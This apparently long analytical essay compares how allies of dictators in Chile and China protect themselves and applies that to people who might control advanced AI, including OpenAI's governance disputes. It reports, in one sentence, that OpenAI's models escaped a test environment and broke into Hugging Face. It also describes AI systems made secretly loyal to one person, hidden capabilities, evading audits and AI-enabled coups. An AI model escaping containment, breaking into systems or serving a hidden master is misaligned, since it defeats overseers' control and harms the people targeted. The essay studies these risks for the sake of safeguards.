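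Whether a party can protect anyone depends partly on when it was founded. Meng and colleagues report that a party formed before a regime takes power usually has its own supporters, whereas one founded by a sitting president usually just serves him. Many ruling parties don't even outlive their first leader.

### Why weak leaders accept limits

If rules work only while allies are strong, a leader has the most reason to accept them when he is weak. Anne Meng's 2020 theory, which she and her colleagues summarise in their review, is based on this point. It assumes that a leader is most vulnerable early on and will grow stronger unless stopped. His rivals can foresee this, so they have a motive to strike at once. A weak leader therefore has to share power to prevent a coup, while a strong one can govern without limits from the start.

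Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, took office without broad support and was easy to depose, so he had to share power. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had led a mass independence movement, and many Ivorians saw him as the father of the nation. No rival could credibly threaten him, so he did not need to make concessions.

Rules that settle a succession may not protect the leader who steps down. When Ahidjo resigned in 1982, his prime minister, Paul Biya, succeeded him as the constitution required. The two men fell out within a year. Ahidjo went into exile, and a court sentenced him to death in his absence.

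In Myerson's model, a leader is most willing to accept limits before he wins. Meng's theory implies that coalition members who missed that chance should bargain soon after the victory, before the leader grows stronger.

### Chile, 1973 to 1988

The commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the country's elected government in September 1973. Pinochet, as head of the oldest service, chaired the junta first and kept the post, although it was meant to rotate every year. A decree of June 1974 made him Supreme Chief of the Nation, and another that December made him President of the Republic. Valenzuela (1997), in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile*, argues that the presidential title placed Pinochet above the other commanders in the military hierarchy, since Chilean officers were used to obeying presidents.

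Some accounts say that Pinochet also made his colleagues accept majority rule, but Valenzuela and Robert Barros agree that the junta still needed unanimity to pass a law. They disagree about what this meant. Valenzuela argues that it gave Pinochet, as president, an immediate veto over a legislature he had already subordinated. Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, stresses that every other commander had the same veto, so Pinochet could not change the law by himself.

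The veto did not save Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander. He opposed Pinochet's January 1978 vote on whether citizens supported the president against foreign criticism, and later called for a timetable for returning to civilian rule. That July, Pinochet and the commanders of the navy and police declared him unfit for his post and removed him. Nearly all the air force's generals left with him. The head of the public audit office, who had also objected to the vote, had already lost his job. Pinochet did not imprison Leigh, who lived until 1999.

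Pinochet then wanted to combine executive and legislative power in a new constitution. According to Barros, the navy and air force commanders stopped him, and the 1980 constitution was a compromise that left the junta as it was. It gave Pinochet eight more years as president and provided that in 1988 the commanders would propose a single candidate for the next term, whom voters would accept or reject.

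Valenzuela sees the same constitution as Pinochet's own project, which later worked against him. Pinochet had built his authority on the title of president, and a Chilean president needed a fixed term and a proper constitution. He expected to win the 1988 vote, but it followed rules written for the permanent constitution, under which he had planned to serve another term. Valenzuela considers those rules an important reason for his defeat. The votes of 1978 and 1980 had taken place without an electoral register. In 1985 the constitutional court, which Pinochet's government had helped to appoint, ruled that an independent electoral court must supervise the next vote.

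On 5 October 1988, voters rejected Pinochet by 54.7 per cent to 43. According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency report *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, the government stopped sending its results to the other commanders early that evening, so they followed the opposition's count. Fernando Matthei, who had replaced Leigh as air force commander, told reporters on his way into the palace that the "No" side seemed to have won. He said this to limit Pinochet's options.

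At about one in the morning, Pinochet asked the junta to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei told him that he had had his chance as the official candidate and had lost. The police commander and the army's own representative on the junta also refused. The tension was so high that one general in the room collapsed with the first signs of a heart attack.

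The report carries a warning that it was not finally evaluated intelligence, and its story makes Matthei look brave. But other evidence supports its account. National Security Archive (2018), a collection of declassified American documents, describes plans by Pinochet's supporters to stage violence as a pretext for cancelling the vote. It also describes how the police refused to obey an order that would have helped the plans succeed.

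Barros has the better evidence about how the junta made laws because he used verbatim transcripts of its meetings, while earlier writers had to work largely from public decrees and rumours. But transcripts reveal less about what commanders were afraid to say, and a commander who expects to lose may not use his veto. Valenzuela's reading explains Leigh's fall more easily.

The two readings are partly compatible, because the rules protected the air force's seat on the junta much better than they protected Leigh. Pinochet could remove Leigh once the other two junta members agreed, but he had to replace him with another air force general, who defied Pinochet ten years later. Pinochet never gained the power to abolish the navy's or the air force's place in the government.

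Other pressures besides the constitution helped the result of Chile's 1988 plebiscite stand. American officials had warned the government and the armed forces against cancelling the vote, and overturning a clear majority with a second coup might have caused heavy bloodshed. Losing was also bearable for Pinochet because he remained president until March 1990 and commander of the army until 1998, which gave him a guaranteed exit backed by soldiers.

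The rules protected hardly anyone outside the junta. Barros finds that before 1980 no institution could restrain the commanders when they agreed, and that the courts failed to protect individuals from the repression after the coup.

### China after Mao

China's leaders adopted their protective rules after the Cultural Revolution, in which Mao had purged many of his oldest comrades, including Deng Xiaoping. After Deng became the most powerful leader in the late 1970s, the party condemned the concentration of power in one person, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Later leaders added an unwritten rule that Politburo members aged 68 or older had to retire at the party congress, which is held every five years.

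Losers also fared better than they had under Mao. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, gave up the party leadership in 1981 and stayed on the Central Committee until 2002. Hu Yaobang lost the leadership in 1987 but kept a Politburo seat. Prosecutors did not pursue serving or retired members of the Politburo's Standing Committee. But Zhao Ziyang, who opposed using force against the protesters of 1989, spent his last fifteen years under house arrest.

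The rules were never neutral. Deng and other retired or semi-retired elders decided the fates of Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang regardless of formal procedures. Jiang Zemin, the party leader from 1989, benefited when an age limit removed his rival Qiao Shi in 1997, although Jiang himself was over 70. But Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002, Hu Jintao handed over all his main posts within months of the 2012 congress, and for a while Chinese leaders could expect to live into old age after losing office.

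Xi Jinping took over the party and the military command together in November 2012. The first major breach of the old restraint came soon afterwards, when the party investigated Zhou Yongkang, a retired Standing Committee member who had run the police and courts. In 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison for corruption. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The party leadership and the command of the armed forces matter far more than the presidency, and neither had ever had a written term limit.

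At the 2022 party congress, Xi took a third term as party leader and kept his close ally General Zhang Youxia as a deputy chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Zhang was 72 and would have retired under the previous age rule.

In October 2025 the party expelled the commission's other deputy chairman, He Weidong, and eight other senior officers. Investigators announced cases against Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, in January 2026. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that their removal from the state commission on 28 August left it with two active members, including Xi, down from seven.

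On 21 September the Politburo expelled both men from the party. The official statement, in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), accused them of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes in return for promotions. The commission had already expelled them from the armed forces. Their cases were to go to military prosecutors, and the Central Committee still had to confirm their expulsion from the party at its next full meeting.

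Li (2026) cites an American research institute's estimate that more than 100 senior Chinese commanders have probably been purged since 2022. Her report, *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, appeared in the Epoch Times, a newspaper very hostile to the Chinese government. She adds that senior officers in the national legislature were legally protected from arrest until they lost their seats. Such a rule gives officers very little protection if the leader's side can cancel it before using its police.

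The bribery charges may be true. Officers in China have bought and sold promotions for decades, so a leader can find real evidence against almost any rival. Outsiders can't tell whether Xi acted against Zhang because Zhang was corrupt, because he had become too powerful, or both. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the purges tightened Xi's control over the armed forces but left important posts vacant.

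### What the cases share

The theories say that a rule needs allies who could fight back, and that they must be able to see when the leader breaks it. The four clearest tests in Chile and China suggest that seeing the breach is the easier part:

| What the leader wanted | Who might have stopped him | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The presidency of Chile, 1974 | Three commanders, each with his own force | Accepted it, but kept their vetoes over laws |
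| Leigh's removal, 1978 | The commanders of the navy and police | Helped |
| Emergency powers in Chile, 1988 | The junta, whose signatures he needed | Refused |
| No presidential term limit in China, 2018 | The party's leaders and the legislature | Approved it almost unanimously |

Everyone who mattered could see what was happening in all four cases. A secret breach that nobody noticed would not appear in a table like this, so these cases can't show that openness is unimportant. The Chilean commanders who helped against Leigh in 1978 had their own forces, but his fall did not obviously threaten them. In 1988 Pinochet was asking for powers that he could have used against anyone, and he wanted the commanders to sign the document. China's leaders had no separate armed forces in 2018. A Politburo member who objected would have had to rely on colleagues for support, while Xi controlled the army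 and the investigators.

A member should therefore ask who else would lose something if the leader broke the rule protecting him, and what that person could do about it. In Chile that person was another commander with aircraft or ships. The generals in Beijing commanded far larger forces, but they all answered to Xi through a single chain of command.

### Do the rules add anything?

A sceptic can argue that armed force alone protects a leader's allies. On this view, the leader respects the rules when his allies are strong and changes them when his allies are weak, so the rules reflect the balance of power without affecting it.

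Meng and colleagues admit that the sceptic's argument is hard to refute. If a leader obeys a rule because he fears a coup, no coup occurs, and he looks the same as a leader who obeys out of habit. Boix and Svolik's finding about legislatures partly supports the sceptic, because it suggests that institutions disappear when power shifts towards the leader.

However, in their theory, rules can do something that force can't. If two groups of allies have the same weapons but only one has a council, the other will sometimes rebel against an honest leader by mistake. The council helps only in intermediate cases, where the allies are strong enough to threaten the leader but can't see what he is doing. In the model of the leader who cheats his supporters one at a time, openness likewise matters only if he is neither very weak nor very strong.

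Myerson thinks a rule can also strengthen the allies, by giving each of them a reason to expect the others to act when the leader breaks it. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations matter much when men are risking their lives, and put more weight on who holds power and what each stands to gain.

The night of the Chilean plebiscite offers some support for Myerson. The commanders had lived with Pinochet's dominance for years, and nothing suggests that the navy or the air force had suddenly become better armed than the army. The constitution set a date, a public count and a yes-or-no question, so each commander could guess that the others would recognize a breach at the same moment. Matthei had discussed the danger beforehand with the police commander, but not with the head of the navy. American pressure and the size of the "No" vote also made it easier for the commanders to refuse, and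 nobody can say whether they would have resisted without them.

China is a different test because its succession rules outlived Deng, whose authority had backed them. He died in 1997, yet Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002 and Hu did the same in 2012. If only Deng's power had mattered, the rules should have collapsed sooner. The sceptic's best reply is that a new balance of power had replaced the old one, since Jiang still had many allies in the leadership when Hu's turn came to leave, though that balance had also gone by 2018.

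## How would advanced AI change a member's chances?

Saddam needed guards to lead men out of the hall in Baghdad, and Xi needs investigators to purge his generals. Such people can refuse, delay or change sides, and much of a coalition member's safety depends on that. If machines that always obeyed the leader did this work instead, members would lose that protection.

Transformative AI means AI able to do most of the work on which economies, governments and armies now depend. Its controllers, the people who jointly decide what it does, would be a ruling coalition that needed far fewer helpers. Nobody has yet controlled AI this powerful, so the only evidence comes from arguments and models. Some suggest that a member of the coalition would be in much more danger, and others that he could be safer than any past minister.

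### A leader who can do without allies

The main danger is that AI systems could do all the work a leader now needs people for and obey only him, so that he could replace everyone who had helped him, including his closest allies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI. The report is about how a few people could use AI to take over a country, but much of its argument also applies to relations among those few. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about a ruler's supporters, who can abandon or overthrow him.

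In Myerson's model, the leader accepts a council that could depose him because no captain would otherwise fight for him. A leader with an automated army doesn't need to recruit captains, so he doesn't have this reason to accept a council.

A member might not notice a colleague gaining power through AI. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve a whole institution but really works for one person. They think an executive inside an AI project is most likely to create such a system, especially once AI has replaced the engineers who might have caught him. He may have to do it only once, because a secretly loyal system that helps build the next generation can make that one secretly loyal too. An executive could also demand unmonitored use of the strongest models, perhaps on the grounds that monitoring slows him down, and then hide how capable they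 are, which would make it harder for his colleagues to judge his power.

In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson suggested that a plotter could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A member therefore can't feel safe just because most of the systems have no secret loyalties.

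Plotters inside a company would have reason to hesitate, because a test invented five years later could expose them if somebody had kept a copy of the model. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone who has taught an AI to hide its loyalties from others should also worry that it is hiding something from him. Davidson agreed that this worry would restrain a company that already feared losing control of its AI, but doubted that it would stop one that was deploying its systems everywhere anyway. A head of state has less need for secrecy, because he can openly claim that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief.

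A leader who doesn't need his allies may not need to fear them either, which could make him less likely to harm them. He would also have less to gain from taking their share. Suppose AI raises the spoils from 100 a year to 10,000. The leader could then give each of four colleagues 100, as much as the whole group used to divide, and still keep 96 per cent. The colleagues would survive and be rich, but they would have no say in decisions and no way to make him keep paying.

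### Five members and a small shift in power

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 are all safe under majority rule. The strongest member's power of 20 is just below the other four's combined 22, a gap small enough that AI could easily upset the balance.

| What changes | New powers | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five |
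| The strongest member builds up his own forces | 3, 4, 5, 10, 23 | Only the strongest |
| The second-strongest member loses some of his | 3, 4, 5, 7, 20 | Only the strongest |
| The strongest takes 2 from the second-strongest by hacking | 3, 4, 5, 8, 22 | Only the strongest |
| AI adds 10 to everyone's power | 13, 14, 15, 20, 30 | 13, 14 and 20 |

At 23, the strongest member has more than half of the new total of 45. He can rule alone, and nobody else is safe.

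He can reach the same position without gaining anything if the member with 10 falls to 7, which could happen without an attack. A research director may be powerful because his company can't easily replace his researchers. Brookings attributes the power of AI staff over their executives to supply and demand, and notes that staff once got a fired boss back by threatening to leave together. If AI could do their work, that threat would no longer be effective, and the director would lose power along with them.

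Hacking is the most efficient method, because the attacker can gain control of the weapons his victim loses. The strongest member has to build more than 2 units of new power to outweigh the other four, but he needs to steal only a little more than 1 from them.

The last row shows that equal access to AI can prevent one-man rule and still leave the five no longer safe together. If AI gives everyone the same amount of extra power, the total is now 92, and the members with 13, 14 and 20 hold 47 of it. That is enough to remove the other two, including the one who used to be the strongest. The three can then stop, because none of them has more power than his two partners combined.

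A purge could also start merely because members expect a shift. Suppose everyone expects member 20 to reach 23 next year. The other four could still remove him today, but member 10 used to refuse because members 3, 4 and 5 would then remove member 10 too. Now member 10 will be removed whatever he does, so he may as well help them remove member 20 and hope they spare him. Member 20 can foresee this, so he has a reason to hide his progress.

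### Who can watch whom?

In the simplified version of Svolik's theory, the allies have to act on unreliable signs. AI could check every payment, appointment and troop movement and report the results to all members. Suppose a worrying sign follows 90 per cent of power grabs instead of 60 per cent, and false alarms occur in 2 per cent of years without one instead of 20 per cent. If the rest of the example stays the same, the leader grabs power about once in 46 years instead of once in four, and his yearly risk of losing office falls from about 12 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

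This works because the allies receive the reports. If only the leader receives them, he can watch for plots, and a coup becomes less likely to succeed. If his surveillance cuts the chance of success from 60 to 50 per cent in the same example, a coup is worth only 37.5 to the allies. That is less than the 40 they would have after a power grab, so they will tolerate the power grab. The leader has then moved from a contested to an established dictatorship with no additional soldiers.

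Forethought's report recommends that AI projects tell several independent parties who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. It also proposes building systems that alert those parties when someone asks for help with a coup. But coalition members would have to trust the systems that do the monitoring. A system secretly loyal to its owner could give everyone else misleading advice, much as a police chief with his own files could mislead a politburo.

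AI might also help members of a divided elite, like those Kaire describes, find out what their colleagues think. A trusted AI go-between could ask each member privately whether the leader should go, and reveal the answers only if enough of them said yes. The same method would also let some members organize to get rid of a colleague. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that tools of this kind are dual-use, since whatever helps people coordinate also helps people who want to stage a coup.

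### When a few weeks are enough

Member 20 needs just over 10 per cent more power to rule alone. If his power doubles every year while everyone else's stays the same, he will have enough in about seven weeks. If it doubles every month, he will have enough in about four days. Khrushchev survived in 1957 because his supporters had time to fly the Central Committee to Moscow. A company's directors also need time to notice a problem, take advice and call a meeting.

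AI companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues argue that once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous gap in ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts political or military authority. It therefore argues that a country that won a race to build such a system might not stay stable internally. Hadshar raises a similar concern about ordinary checks on power, which developed over centuries to work at human speed.

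A member whose AI is a few weeks ahead of the others' is like the new leader in Sudduth's model, who purges while his colleagues are temporarily weak. That member knows he will lose his advantage when the others catch up, and they may want to strike before he can use it.

Physical constraints should slow this down. Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than have one general-purpose model run every drone and robot directly. Other people or weaker AI systems might inspect these systems for flaws, and making all of them secretly obey one person could be very hard. He is also unsure whether a head of state could stage a coup with better AI alone if no loyal systems were already in place. A lead of weeks is therefore probably most dangerous once automated weapons are widespread.

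### A small risk over a very long time

A member who faces a 1 per cent risk of removal each year can reasonably expect to finish his career. Over a century, however, the same annual risk gives him about a 63 per cent chance of being removed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
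| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The first row is roughly the rate at which leaders expelled members after regime change coups, according to Goldring and Matthews. A minister in his sixties has little reason to care about the later columns, but AI could give him one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argued that AI as capable as people would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years. A later edition, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), adds that new biotechnology might greatly extend human lives, which would give people a selfish reason to want stability.

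The danger could also come much sooner. Finnveden and colleagues point out that social conflict and new technology cause most wars and shifts of power, and AI could speed up both. If a century's worth of upheaval happened in five years, a member might face most of that 63 per cent risk before he retired. They conclude that decision-makers may need much more stable institutions just to keep their power and avoid violence during their natural lifetimes.

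The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk would probably fall if the group's arrangements held. An annual risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade adds up to about 18 per cent over a century, and the total hardly rises after that. A member who expects to rule for a very long time should therefore care less about the first year's risk than about whether anything is making the risk fall.

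### An agreement that no member can change

AI might eventually do what no court in a dictatorship can, and make rulers keep their promises to one another. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about values could agree on a compromise, build AI systems to uphold it and give those systems the military power to enforce it. They call this a possible solution to commitment problems. For a small group of controllers, it might work like this:

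1. The members agree on a rule, for example that nobody may imprison a colleague or cut off his access to the AI without a fair trial.
2. They train AI systems to uphold the rule, and test them in many simulated crises designed to make them break it.
3. They give these systems enough force to defeat any member or faction.
4. They store copies in many places. In a doubtful case, they start several fresh copies in the original state and follow the majority's judgment.

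The rule would have its own army to enforce it, so a leader could no longer ignore it once his allies grew weak. This would answer sceptics who think that rules only reflect the balance of power.

It would also make the enforcer the most valuable thing to control, since a member who could secretly alter it would have more force than all the others combined. The members would need to verify that the enforcer was loyal to the agreement rather than to any particular person. Davidson and colleagues say that auditors should be able to examine a model's internals, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests on models that were deliberately given a secret loyalty. Auditors without inside access usually missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data reliably found the samples that had planted it.

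No member could be allowed to change the enforcer alone. The Forethought report proposes that separate teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code. It also recommends storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the model. Five controllers could each keep a copy of the fingerprint and check the model against it whenever they liked.

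The agreement would also fail if one member had hidden access to a stronger system, because he could use it to attack the enforcer. Security would have to hold even against the project's most senior people, who are the most likely to have or demand special permissions. However, Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that a well-meaning company might build in a secret way to disable its systems if a government misused them, and that audits for hidden access would remove this safeguard too. A weak member of the group might want a secret off switch for the same reason, and his colleagues would be right to fear it.

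Someone must also decide what the rule means in unexpected cases. Davidson and colleagues warn that if powerful AI systems always deferred to a committee of interpreters, the committee could stage a coup. In a group of five, any three could declare that the other two had broken the agreement. If the systems followed the text alone, a member could look for loopholes. The systems might instead predict what the committee would decide in good faith, but Davidson and colleagues concede that this is harder to define. They recommend testing the rules on as many strange cases as possible before relying on them.

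Enforceable promises could even make some members less safe. In the original five-person example, member 3 won't help member 20 remove the others because member 20 could then remove him too. If AI could guarantee member 20's promise to spare him, member 3 would help, and his share of the spoils would rise from 7 to 13 per cent. The other three were safe only because these two could not trust each other. An agreement would therefore protect everyone only if it included all five members and took effect before any smaller group could make its own.

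Nobody yet knows how to build such an enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not worked out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually prevent its goals from drifting, but they say much less about whether anyone would do this. Hadshar is also unsure whether AI will ever be able to enforce agreements permanently.

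### Are executives and investors like a junta?

The people most likely to control advanced AI at first are company executives, government officials and perhaps large investors. Most of them are bound by laws that a junta can ignore. An executive who loses a boardroom fight usually stays free and keeps his shares, and he can start a rival company, as AI researchers often do. This contradicts Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that losers get nothing and never return. The figures on prison and execution from ruling bodies like the Soviet Politburo are almost no guide to his risks, and the 3 per cent yearly rate of expulsion after coups isn't an estimate of his chance of losing his job.

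There is also little precedent for a company seizing a country. Davidson could think only of cases like the "banana republics", where rich American companies operated in very poor countries. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had attempted a coup. He suggested that this is because weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and because an army buys from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a company whose AI designed all the army's weapons would not need other companies to join it.

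Officials more closely resemble the coalition members in the evidence on purges, especially in countries that are already autocratic. Davidson thinks that leaders in China and Russia have completed at least half of the steps towards an AI-enabled takeover. The evidence largely applies to these leaders' colleagues, but AI could make the leaders less dependent on them.

By contrast, a company needs an investor's money before it succeeds, and afterwards he relies on courts and directors to protect his share. If the company became strong enough to ignore the courts, he would be in the same position as Naif's officers in Baghdad, whose allies needed them only until the victory.

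The law may already restrain insiders less than it used to. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, argues that technology investors and executives have won changes in American state corporate law that give company insiders more power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case, which he considers unlikely, that includes governments creating a separate legal and regulatory regime for AI companies and then drawing the companies into the security services. In that case, the executives would have to worry about the head of state as well as one another.

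The historical evidence therefore becomes more relevant as the controllers escape outside enforcement. While police can still enter a data centre with a court order, a controller's contract protects him much as it would in any other business. If AI gives one of his colleagues enough force to turn the police away, the contract protects him no better than Pinochet's promise to rotate the chairmanship protected the other members of Chile's junta. This could happen without any change to the company's rules or the country's laws, and if the colleague was hiding what his systems could do, he might be the only person who knew it had happened.

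## Would fear of a split push controllers of AI toward protective rules?

A 2017 quarrel among four founders of OpenAI may be the best-documented case of prospective controllers of AI bargaining over protective rules before a split. OpenAI, now the company behind ChatGPT, was then a small nonprofit laboratory. The four founders, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They quarrelled over what one of them might do with it.

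### The founders' dispute

By the summer of 2017 the founders had agreed they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computing, and they spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it. OpenAI (2024) released their emails while Musk was suing it, so it had a motive to choose messages that made him look bad. But it printed several at length, including passages that embarrass its own side.

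In mid-September Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that the other founders hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors on a board of seven could keep a newcomer out. Musk would have chosen four. If his appointees followed his wishes, he could have kept his majority indefinitely.

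In a 20 September email titled "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but they feared he would keep it once AGI came closer. He had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they thought a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they also had doubts about Altman and asked why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

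Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. When the proposal failed, he resigned as co-chair in February 2018. In 2023 he started a competing AI company, xAI.

The emails are good evidence that people close to an AI project can foresee one-man control and refuse it, even if they lose their main funder as a result, but much weaker evidence that they do so out of fear for themselves. Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable" if Musk would stay. They were worried about a dictatorship over everybody. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control until then, partly for fear of losing their partners and partly because they thought their equity was "good enough, so why worry?"

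### Altman's removal and return

In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Sutskever had sent a 52-page memo about Altman only to the independent directors, as he confirmed in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*. Fortune (2026) reported from the later trial that the memo described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of setting his executives against one another. Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board also dismissed Altman because he resisted its oversight.

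Four of the six directors had voted for the removal, which was formally enough. But nearly all of OpenAI's 800 or so employees signed a letter telling the board to resign, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. Altman was reinstated four days after his dismissal, according to Good Morning America. Sutskever himself had signed the employees' letter because he thought the company might otherwise collapse. He, Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats. Like the majority that voted against Khrushchev in 1957, the directors had enough votes in one body but lost because other people had more power.

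The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. In March 2024 OpenAI added a whistleblower hotline and several board committees, including one for the company's mission, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024). The hotline may protect an employee who reports misconduct, but it doesn't protect a director who loses the next board dispute.

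### Which of OpenAI's rules lasted?

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit run charitable projects and no longer control the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained 20 concessions before letting a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, compares the old and new rules.

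| Earlier rule | Whom it was meant to protect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the company | The public | The nonprofit alone appoints directors, but shareholders can also remove some of them |
| The nonprofit governs any AGI | The public | OpenAI dropped it |
| Investors' profits are capped | The public, which would benefit from the excess | OpenAI dropped it, and the nonprofit received 26 per cent of the shares |
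| A safety committee oversees new models | The public | The attorneys general made OpenAI keep it, with power to halt a release |

Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit's power over the board comes from a special class of stock, so it would keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary shares. The safety committee has also used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models.

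It is less clear whether these bodies are independent enough. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), in September 2026 Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, so almost the same people both supervised and ran the company. The group also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help it supervise. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. The public does not know whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs.

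The founders' quarrel left a nonprofit that could dismiss the chief executive, and this arrangement lasted about six years. Most of what remains of it survives because outside officials could go to court, and insiders' fear of one another had little to do with it.

Musk's own attempt to use the courts failed. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose, and he wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, but according to DW, the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing of the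 lawsuit was a question of fact.

### From fear to general rules

Musk and Toner lost their places at OpenAI but kept their freedom and property. A member of a group that controlled transformative AI could lose much more if the winner no longer had to obey the courts. One can argue that this danger should lead the group to protect everybody:

1. Any member may lose a future split.
2. He cannot tell beforehand whether he will.
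3. What happens to a loser depends on rules that the group adopted before the split.
4. Each member should therefore support protective rules now.
5. Someone who has lost his place is an ordinary person, so the rules should protect ordinary people.

The first four steps apply the veil of uncertainty and the insurance theory of courts to a new group. The fifth is more ambitious because it extends protection to people who never had anything to bargain with.

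Ginsburg's insurance condition, adjusted for rules that may fail, shows what the argument depends on. A member should support a rule if

p × h × L > c

Here p is his chance of losing, h is the chance that the rule holds when he needs it, L is the harm it would spare him, and c is what he gives up by accepting it, such as private access to the strongest models. Suppose L is 50 and c is 6. A member with a 40 per cent chance of losing should accept any rule that is at least 30 per cent likely to hold. With a 20 per cent chance of losing, he should accept only a rule that is at least 60 per cent likely to hold. With a 10 per cent chance, he should refuse, because even a rule that is certain to hold is worth only 5 to him.

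### Does a member know that he might lose?

People who have just won control of a powerful technology may be overconfident in their luck and judgment. A member who faces a 40 per cent risk but believes it is 10 per cent will turn down a rule that he needs.

The events of November 2023 might change his mind. Within one week, a chief executive lost his job and the directors who had dismissed him lost control of the company. Both sides included intelligent people who knew the organisation well, yet at least one side badly misjudged its own strength. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a change in one member's power can also endanger other members whose own power has not changed.

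But sometimes the strongest member correctly believes he is the strongest, so he has little to insure against. Myerson argues that even this member needs the others' help before victory and has to offer them protection to get it. Musk needed Sutskever and Brockman in 2017 because they could build the technology and were hard to replace. They asked for a structure that no one could dominate, and he left. A strong member who can take his money elsewhere doesn't have to accept limits, although his colleagues may be safer without him.

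Sutskever and Brockman saw that a threat to leave weakens as AGI gets closer. Members who want protective rules should therefore probably insist on them while their departure would still hurt the strongest member.

### Would a rule decide what happens to him?

Sceptics who think rules only reflect the balance of power would doubt the third step. They could point to Altman's dismissal, which followed the rules but still failed because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them.

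The best reply is to write the rule so that the winner needs the cooperation of people he doesn't control, because a rule that only requires him to hold a fair trial leaves him in charge of the trial. The attorneys general could hold OpenAI to its concessions because the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring in court. Controllers beyond the reach of courts would need a substitute, such as requiring several members' keys to start or alter the AI, or building systems to enforce the agreement.

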